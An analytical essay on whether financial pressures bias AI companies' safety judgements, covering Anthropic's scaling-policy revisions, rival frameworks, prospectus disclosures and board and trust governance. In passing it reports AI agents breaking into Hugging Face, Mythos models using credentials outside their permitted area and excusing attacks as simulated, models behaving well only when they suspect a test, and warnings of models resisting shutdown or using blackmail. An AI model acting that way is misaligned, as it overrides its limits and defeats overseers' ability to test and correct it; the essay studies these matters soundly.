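DuPont and Argo's owners both had other businesses and something else to offer customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have neither advantage. Google and Meta, with their advertising income, look more like DuPont, so on financial grounds alone they should find it easiest to admit that alignment is hard. Yet Anthropic has probably said more about the danger than either, so a company's sense of purpose must matter too, although warning people costs a company much less money than stopping development.

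DuPont also had an outside panel and a measurement that it was willing to accept, and nobody has an equally good measurement of alignment. But these five cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. DuPont might have acted without the panel, or might have ignored it if CFCs had been half its sales.

AI companies discuss the danger more openly than any of the five did. Raymond cast doubt on his scientists' forecasts, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly warned about their own technology, and their companies publish research on models that misbehave. It would be hard for them to deny the whole problem now, as Exxon's executives did for years. Challenger seems a closer parallel than Exxon, because openness alone doesn't prevent the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers recorded the O-ring damage and discussed it in formal reviews, which then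 approved the next flight. An AI company could likewise publish a careful account of every incident and come to see the accounts as proof that it has the problem under control.

AI differs from the Challenger case in a more worrying way. NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, so its engineers could see the burned O-rings. An AI system's failures may sometimes be just as visible, as they were when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may leave nothing to inspect, and its clean record would be even weaker evidence of safety than 24 safe flights were. NASA also had a chance to fix its mistake. After Challenger, it grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint, and never lost another shuttle to an O-ring. A company that lost control of a much more capable AI system might not get that chance.

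## Does the AI companies' record show these pressures at work?

AI companies have promised to pause, set thresholds for danger, delayed some models and described their risks to investors. If the consequences of bad news have biased their judgement, as seems to have happened at the rating agencies, we would expect them to have behaved differently from companies that simply follow the evidence.

### What each account predicts

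Call these two possibilities the pressure account and the evidence account.

| | Pressure account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety thresholds | Loosen as models approach them | Change in both directions as knowledge improves |
| The strong conclusion | Comes from people with the least to lose | Comes from people with the best evidence, whatever they own |
| Documents for investors | Sound milder than the staff do | Agree with what the staff say |
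| Calls to slow down | Take the form that costs the speaker least | Come with sacrifices by the speaker |
| The company's own models | Come out on time unless outsiders object | Sometimes wait, at real cost, over problems that only the company knows about |

Both accounts can be partly true of the same company. A fact helps to choose between them only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. If the two accounts start out equally likely, a fact with a 60% chance under the pressure account and a 50% chance under the evidence account would raise the probability of the pressure account to only 55%. If the fact's chance under the evidence account were 10%, that probability would rise to 86%. Much of the companies' record is weaker evidence, like the fact in the first example.

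### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, offers the best test, because the company set thresholds in advance and has revised them in public. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

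Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the work that goes into training. It set the tests to trigger somewhat before the danger point. If a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls this pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

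Anthropic left itself few excuses for not pausing. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that dangerous models were acceptable if other companies' models were already dangerous, because that would encourage a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

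Anthropic soon broadened the escape clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that from the policy's second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

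Many people, including some Anthropic employees, took that promise literally. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to resist the Sirens.

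### Thresholds that moved

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists every revision since 2023. These are the ones that bear most on the pressure account:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself would now prompt more tests instead of triggering ASL-3 | Its models were still at ASL-2 |
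| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define each level's warning tests before reaching the level below | It was two months from its first ASL-3 model |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | It released that model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | It removed the threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and kept a higher one for AI that doubles the pace of progress | It had written two weeks earlier that the lower threshold was getting hard to rule out |
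| 8 July 2026 | The higher threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely kept progress from slowing down | Four months later it told investors that it might cross the threshold "imminently" |

Most of these changes made the rules easier to meet, and several came shortly before a model would have tested them. The timing could reflect either these pressures or learning from experience, since a company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because a company that was only learning from experience should sometimes find that its rules had been too lax. Anthropic did tighten some rules, apparently without delaying a model. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust order outside reviews of its risk reports.

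Some of the loosening had good reasons. Anthropic argued in May 2025 that an amateur bomb-maker was much more likely to trick a public model into helping than to get a stolen copy from an employee. The March change had a weaker reason. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without the ASL-4 warning tests it once promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company added that its current policy did define ASL-4 thresholds, though these were less detailed than the promised tests.

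In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help amateurs make biological weapons, but it couldn't show that the model was dangerous. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These took a great deal of staff time and sometimes blocked harmless requests, and nine months later the evidence about the risk was still ambiguous. This is some of the best evidence that the company will take burdensome precautions when nobody forces it to. The company's safety policy probably helped, because it made the safeguards a shared goal for many departments.

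In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", but it still ruled it out. The company had treated an earlier unclear case as dangerous, when the safeguards were manageable, but it treated this one as safe. However, finding that the model could do this work would not have required a pause. Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned models, and it published a report on much the same subject anyway. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that these pressures were at work.

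### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

With version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic abandoned the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It gave two reasons, one of which was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

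The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by foreign governments, for example, is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. A sentence added in April says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit it to pausing.

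When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had expected that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. It also said that politics in Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards the most capable models would need, such as security against the best-equipped government hackers.

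The other reason was that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wanted to remove this kind of pressure. Under the old policy, Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky said he had felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He thought a pause could do the company extreme damage while bringing the public little benefit. He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

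A strict rule meant to make a company safer can also make it less likely to admit that the rule applies. By the earlier formula, a self-interested company raises an alarm when the chance of danger exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm to the company from a false alarm and M is the harm to it from a missed danger. If both are 5 units, the company will declare a threshold crossed when it is more than 50% sure. If the declaration also forces it to stop training, and F rises to 45 while M stays at 5, it will wait until it is more than 90% sure.

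Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence that the consequences of a conclusion have put pressure on the people who would have to reach it. He ran the policy from inside the company and is married to Anthropic's president, so few people know the company better or would lose more from a pause. He also wanted to change the policy, which gave him a reason to stress its faults. His belief that the pressure didn't alter any decision deserves less weight, because the buyers' agents in the experiment on valuing a company also knew about their bias and still greatly underestimated it.

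Anthropic could have removed the perverse incentive by letting somebody else judge whether it had reached its thresholds, but it mostly chose to remove the penalty for reaching them. Karnofsky expected this to make honesty easier. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically faster AI research, which no longer requires a pause. The disclosure fits his prediction and the idea that consequences affect what the company is willing to say. But it is only modest support for either, because Anthropic's models were much stronger by then and it had a new reason to speak up under securities law.

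### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz thinks it was. The old escape clause let Anthropic lower its standards if someone else had already made the world more dangerous, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. People had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, said employees had once assured him that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and when that assurance failed, they offered him the scaling policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

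Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but he thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. In his view, a company that stopped only because of an ill-judged promise would look as if its own mistake had forced it to stop and it now wanted to hold everyone else back. He still thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

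Anthropic's defenders mostly argue that the promise was bad for safety. Karnofsky says rigid commitments can lock a company into the wrong work. He suspects the old policy's emphasis on guarding models from theft drew effort away from dull but useful improvements in general security. He also thinks pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how willing governments and other companies would be to cooperate.

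Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first, then more positively. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic another perverse incentive, to argue that its own model added little to the world's risk. They preferred the last option and valued the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also noted that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

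The argument from competition is harder to accept as something Anthropic had newly learned. Competition was already fierce in 2023, when Anthropic considered rivals' behaviour and decided in its footnote that dangerous models elsewhere would not excuse its own. It accepted part of the argument in October 2024, but dropped the pause commitment only once its leaders thought models might well reach the costly thresholds within two years. We would expect that timing if these pressures were at work. However, Anthropic had learned that its tests were ambiguous and that governments were slower than it had hoped. It also admitted that it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always pass, and it chose to take the criticism instead. A company that was fooling itself would more likely have kept the promise and quietly made it easy to meet.

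Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he was right, Anthropic was never likely to keep its 2023 promise, and its mistake was to let people think otherwise. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both frameworks now make some allowance for rivals that take fewer precautions.

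| Framework | When the company would hold back | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | When safeguards are not ready for the next level | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When safeguards are not ready for the next level | It may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | When it is clearly ahead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | No promise to delay |
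| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at "high" capability without adequate safeguards, and no further development at "critical" until it has specified some | It may lower its requirements, after saying so publicly and judging that this adds little to the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general release at a critical level until a review approves the case for safety | Whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
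| Meta, February 2025 | It stops developing a model whose critical risk it cannot reduce | It counts only dangers that its model would uniquely make possible |

Anthropic made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals did in October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind and six months before OpenAI. The other two seem to have attracted much less criticism, probably because their original promises had sounded less firm. Meta's rule works differently but has a similar effect. It covers a model only if that model alone would make a disaster possible, so it would no longer apply if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. Anthropic had rejected that excuse in a footnote in 2023. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 set a definite but very loose limit, under which xAI would deploy a model that lied less than half the time on a standard test of honesty.

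So many companies may have reached similar terms because each saw correctly that stopping alone would achieve little, or because each found that argument welcome. An earlier promise gives better evidence of which explanation is right. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and 11 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below agreed limits. Because they made that promise together, it could have eased the fear of stopping alone. Within two years, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each separately added or widened an exception for rivals' behaviour. None of them first tried in public to hold the others to the promise, as a company that regretted being unable to pause might have done.

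### What investors hear and what the staff say

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to describe risks, whereas SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard it. It also warned that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. David Hsu of the Wharton School says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

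Mowshowitz found the prospectus much too mild, noting that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The wording quoted in the press partly supports him. Anthropic warns of danger if AI systems are misused, turned into weapons or given too much autonomy, but doesn't name who might do so, and several of the warnings end with possible harm to its business. However, risk factors exist to tell investors how they might lose money, and lawyers write them partly to protect the company from lawsuits. A long list of dangers helps provide that protection, and a dry tone is customary, so neither is much evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

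Comparing the prospectus with what a senior employee said seven weeks earlier is more informative. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Hubinger, by then head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, investors got a considerably softer assessment. The pressure account predicts such a gap, but a prospectus presents a whole company's position, and Hubinger was giving his own opinion.

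His statement is also evidence against a simple version of the pressure account, in which people with a lot to lose are quieter. He had worked at Anthropic since 2023, so he probably owned shares worth a great deal, and he spoke while the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public. However, he expressed a very worried form of the weak conclusion. Having no plan yet is a reason to look for one, and he stayed to do so. Coxon, who did conclude that the companies should not be building such systems under present conditions, would not have received any Anthropic shares for another two months.

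In November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

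Some people inside both companies have reached the strong conclusion, or something close to it, and the companies have not. This pattern fits the pressure account well, since a chief executive would lose far more than an ordinary employee by reaching that conclusion. It also fits an honest disagreement in which the leaders happen to be more hopeful. In addition, people who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The companies' replies are less informative than the report, because both companies spoke of slowing down but neither said what finding would make it stop.

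### Optimism and what supports it

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI safety, has accused Anthropic's leaders of expressing more optimism than the company's own documents justified. The accusation has some merit. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though alignment might be unsolvable in practice until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It has published no such evidence about systems much more capable than people. Anthropic says that models' awareness of being tested limits what its safety tests can show, and its head of alignment science says the company has no plan for superintelligence. Amodei still writes that he believes AI can be built safely.

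He could answer that his belief is conditional. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and he has called for a slower pace because he doesn't think success is assured. Someone can also reasonably believe more than they can prove. But the 2023 document called for evidence to justify carrying on, and an unproven belief can't replace that evidence.

The pressure account predicts optimism that runs ahead of the evidence, but the selection described earlier explains Amodei's optimism about as well. He held much the same view before he had a company to protect, and people without that view rarely start AI companies. Samin's method also works best against companies that write down their standards. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, have published far less about what evidence should make them stop, so nobody can show that their optimism goes beyond what their own standards allow.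 Anthropic's openness about its standards reflects well on it, and this difference in what companies publish is a reason not to compare them by how often critics catch them in a contradiction.

### Holding back, and paying for safety

The best evidence against the pressure account is that companies have sometimes responded to bad news by pausing or delaying training and releases. OpenAI stopped part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and delayed the release of Astra, at a cost it described as significant. Anthropic put off training its next base model and paused general releases of new frontier models.

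Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's. OpenAI's break-in had affected another company, and customers and officials were asking questions, so OpenAI might have paused to protect its reputation even if it cared little about alignment. Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to delay training in November, in the weeks around its share sale. But one reason Anthropic gave was protection against theft, which also guards its most valuable property. The waiting period it imposes on its own new models is also much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone, as we would expect if these pressures were at work.

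These holds show that AI companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. But the companies expected to fix the problem in every case, so the holds don't show the more important thing here, which is whether a company will avoid concluding that a problem has no fix in sight.

Budgets might show how seriously a company takes the possibility that alignment is hard. Anthropic disclosed in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety, as Hindustan Times reports. In its draft prospectus, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. Whether 6% is low depends on what counts as safety and whether the researchers could have used more. Studying a finished model often takes much less computing power than training a new one. Figures over time would be more useful, since a company following the evidence would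 presumably have raised the share after the summer's incidents.

OpenAI's record is easier to judge, because it set its own target. In July 2023 it promised its new team for controlling superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The following May, Fortune reported that, according to several people familiar with the matter, the team had never received anything near that share and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. The company had decided for itself how much computing power the problem deserved, then apparently put other uses first. New evidence doesn't easily explain the change, because nothing learned in those ten months had made alignment look easier.

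### The "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, a judgement that leaves considerable room for interpretation. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But the model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In UK AISI's tests of an early version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

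If the 96% figure also held in Anthropic's test, and the model misbehaved only when it didn't suspect a test, then all the misbehaviour came from the remaining 4% of scenarios. The model would therefore misbehave in about 78% of real situations (3.1 ÷ 4). If suspicion made no difference, the real rate would be 3.1%. It could even be lower, because Mythos 5 sometimes excused its attacks by reasoning that the targets were simulated. The figures come from different tests, and a rate as high as 78% is unlikely because models often say they might be in a test without being sure, but the test score alone can't rule it out.

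Anthropic disclosed all of this and said that the signs of suspicion make the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. It called the risk "low", which is less reassuring than the "very low" it gave a similar risk in its February report on Opus 4.6. The sharp fall from Mythos 5 is good news however it is interpreted, and an impartial assessor might well have said "low" too.

If these pressures are at work, a company will choose a rating that lets it go ahead when the evidence could support several. Anthropic did choose such a rating here, but it would have done the same if that rating was simply correct. Assessors who saw the same data and owned no shares in Anthropic could help to show which explanation is right, especially if they had to choose their rating before they knew Anthropic's.

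## Can boards, trusts and charters act against a company's financial interest?

An assessor with no shares in Anthropic could give it an honest rating, but someone with authority would still have to act on a bad one and accept the losses. Anthropic and OpenAI each have an unusual body whose job is to put the company's mission ahead of money. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI has a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. Four questions help to judge whether such a body could stop a company from building its next model:

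1. Who chooses its members?
2. How does it find out what is going on?
3. What does the law let it do?
4. If it used its powers, would its decision last?

### Five days at OpenAI

Only one AI company's board has seriously tested such powers. In November 2023, a charity controlled OpenAI's business, and the charity's directors had no duty to make money for investors. Sam Altman had helped design this arrangement to protect the company from commercial pressure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

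OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman without asking anyone. But many employees owned shares, and investors had been about to buy some of those shares at a price valuing OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him, then offered jobs at the same pay to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, were off the board.

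OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Sam Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. The employees' shares gave them a reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft's offer to hire them let them threaten to leave without giving up their pay. Money may not have been their main reason, since many of them admired Altman and the board barely explained its decision. But a board that stopped development altogether would cost its staff much more money than a change of chief executive.

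An independent review blamed the dispute on a breakdown in trust and concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still disagree about what happened. Directors who could show their staff evidence of a serious danger might keep more of their support.

OpenAI's board was badly placed to gather such evidence. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

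An owner can also bypass a board without removing anyone. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would oversee the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever, which owned the business, sold the Israeli part of it to a local company that kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board sued, but the court refused to block the sale.

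### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the new company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can delay or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own safety thresholds would allow. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that on questions of safety and security, the directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance the two.

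Anthropic's Trust has no power over a model as direct as this. But when the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation also started with a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. If its committee halted an important model, the Foundation would have less money for its charitable work.

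The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing those agents internally. To intervene, the committee would also have needed to know about the agents. Warnings took weeks to reach OpenAI's leaders, so a committee that relied on those leaders for information would have heard even later.

OpenAI might also try to weaken the arrangement before it sells shares to the public. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because it was making a listing difficult. The attorneys general could refuse, which gives the Foundation a protection that the 2023 board lacked, but they couldn't stop employees from leaving.

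### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has divided the right to vote from the right to profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on | Does it have a financial value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Ordinary matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
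| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only one | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, who share the only one | Ordinary matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

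The cover of Anthropic's prospectus confirms the founders' 50.1% and states that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members", which includes any empty seats. In late October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), explains that before the listing the chief executive broke any tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to stop training.

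### How the Trust could stop the company

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 with places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have elected their successors.

Suppose the trustees came to believe that Anthropic should stop training new models, and its managers disagreed. The trustees could respond in three steps:

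1. They could advise the board to stop. They couldn't order it to, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes.
2. If the board refused, they could replace the directors whom the Trust elects.
3. The new directors could then vote for a stop, or for a new chief executive who would carry it out. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

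Replacing the directors is harder than it looks, because the Trust doesn't fully control its fourth seat. The Chinese news site ifeng, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

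A full board has seven members, so a decision needs four votes. The Trust can freely choose three directors and the founders can choose three, so the designated director has the deciding vote when the two sides disagree. If the committee and the staff both side with the founders, the Trust can't appoint a majority. This helps explain why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

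The staff don't have equal votes either. Mowshowitz found that Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. If each pledged share carried one vote, an early employee who pledged half of 200,000 vested shares would get 100,000 votes, and a recent employee who pledged a quarter of 4,000 would get 1,000. This gives the most influence to people who are giving away a lot of money, and they may care more than most about Anthropic's mission. But their gifts lose value when the share price falls, and many of them have spent years on the work that the Trust would be trying to stop.

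The staff vote could also help the Trust. If most of these employees agreed that the next model was too dangerous, the committee's refusal would only delay the change. Axios' report that many employees doubt their strongest models can be safely released makes such a majority less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago. A vote in the Trust's favour would also make a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened much less likely.

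Investors may be able to remove the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the Trust's design, describes a safeguard that stockholders could use with a supermajority. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. In June 2026 Fortune still treated the stockholders' power as a key difference from OpenAI. According to loops, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October, so outsiders couldn't check how the safeguard worked. If it counts ordinary votes, investors can't use it to remove the Trust without the support of the founders, who now hold more than half of those votes.

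### Control by the founders

According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote. If no majority agrees, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. So if the founders could not reach a majority on whether to stop, public investors would in effect fill the three seats that the founders normally control.

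This arrangement would be very useful if the founders concluded that alignment was hard. Investors could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote out the founders' directors or force the company to accept a takeover. Anthropic also warned them in its prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its leaders therefore can't plausibly say that shareholders would prevent them from halting AI development.

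Lichtenberg points out that the founders could also give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Each would then have about $400 million instead of roughly $20 billion, and would gain much less from a higher share price.

But the founders also have the most to defend if the project turns out to be a mistake. In the study of Californian banks, new senior managers recognised bad loans sooner, but new directors made no difference. The Trust can bring in new directors, but replacing the managers would take a majority of the board, which the founders may be able to prevent.

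Protection from shareholders doesn't always favour caution. For years, Meta resisted shareholders' attempts to raise concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so shareholders who wanted more caution couldn't force him to act. Anthropic's shareholders would be just as powerless if they thought its founders were taking too much risk.

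Founder control doesn't show that a company is willing to lose money either. Investors often accept it because they expect the founder to earn them high returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

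Anthropic's founders will lose their controlling vote if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it. The employees' Class E shares would expire at the same time, so the Trust would no longer face a staff vote over its fourth director. KSL reports that the board would then become staggered, so only some directors would face election each year and a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at once. These changes would make the Trust much stronger, but they may come too late. The founders have stayed together since they started the company in 2021, and Amodei fears dangerous swarms of AI agents within a year.

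### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have weaker checks. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. It has internal safety councils, but their members work for the company they are judging.

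Meta has an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post but has no power over how the company trains AI. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, as The Straits Times notes.

Google, Meta and xAI each promised an independent board committee in September's White House accord, and these committees could learn a lot if they questioned researchers directly. But at Meta and SpaceX, one person controls the votes that elect the board. None of these companies has an outside body that can choose most of its directors, as Anthropic's Trust can, or halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

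### What the trustees know

Anthropic's trustees can judge bad news without worrying about their own shares. This removes one source of bias, but others probably remain, since even the agents on a fixed fee in the buyers-and-sellers experiment came to favour their own side. People who agree to serve on the Trust probably think Anthropic's project is worthwhile, and they choose their own colleagues and successors. Someone who accepted the strong conclusion might not want to join, or might have trouble getting elected.

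The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of their information. When the company created the Trust, it promised to notify the trustees of actions that could significantly alter the business. But an alignment failure can begin as an odd test result that nobody considers important enough to report. The trustees can now order outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which should help if they know what to ask for.

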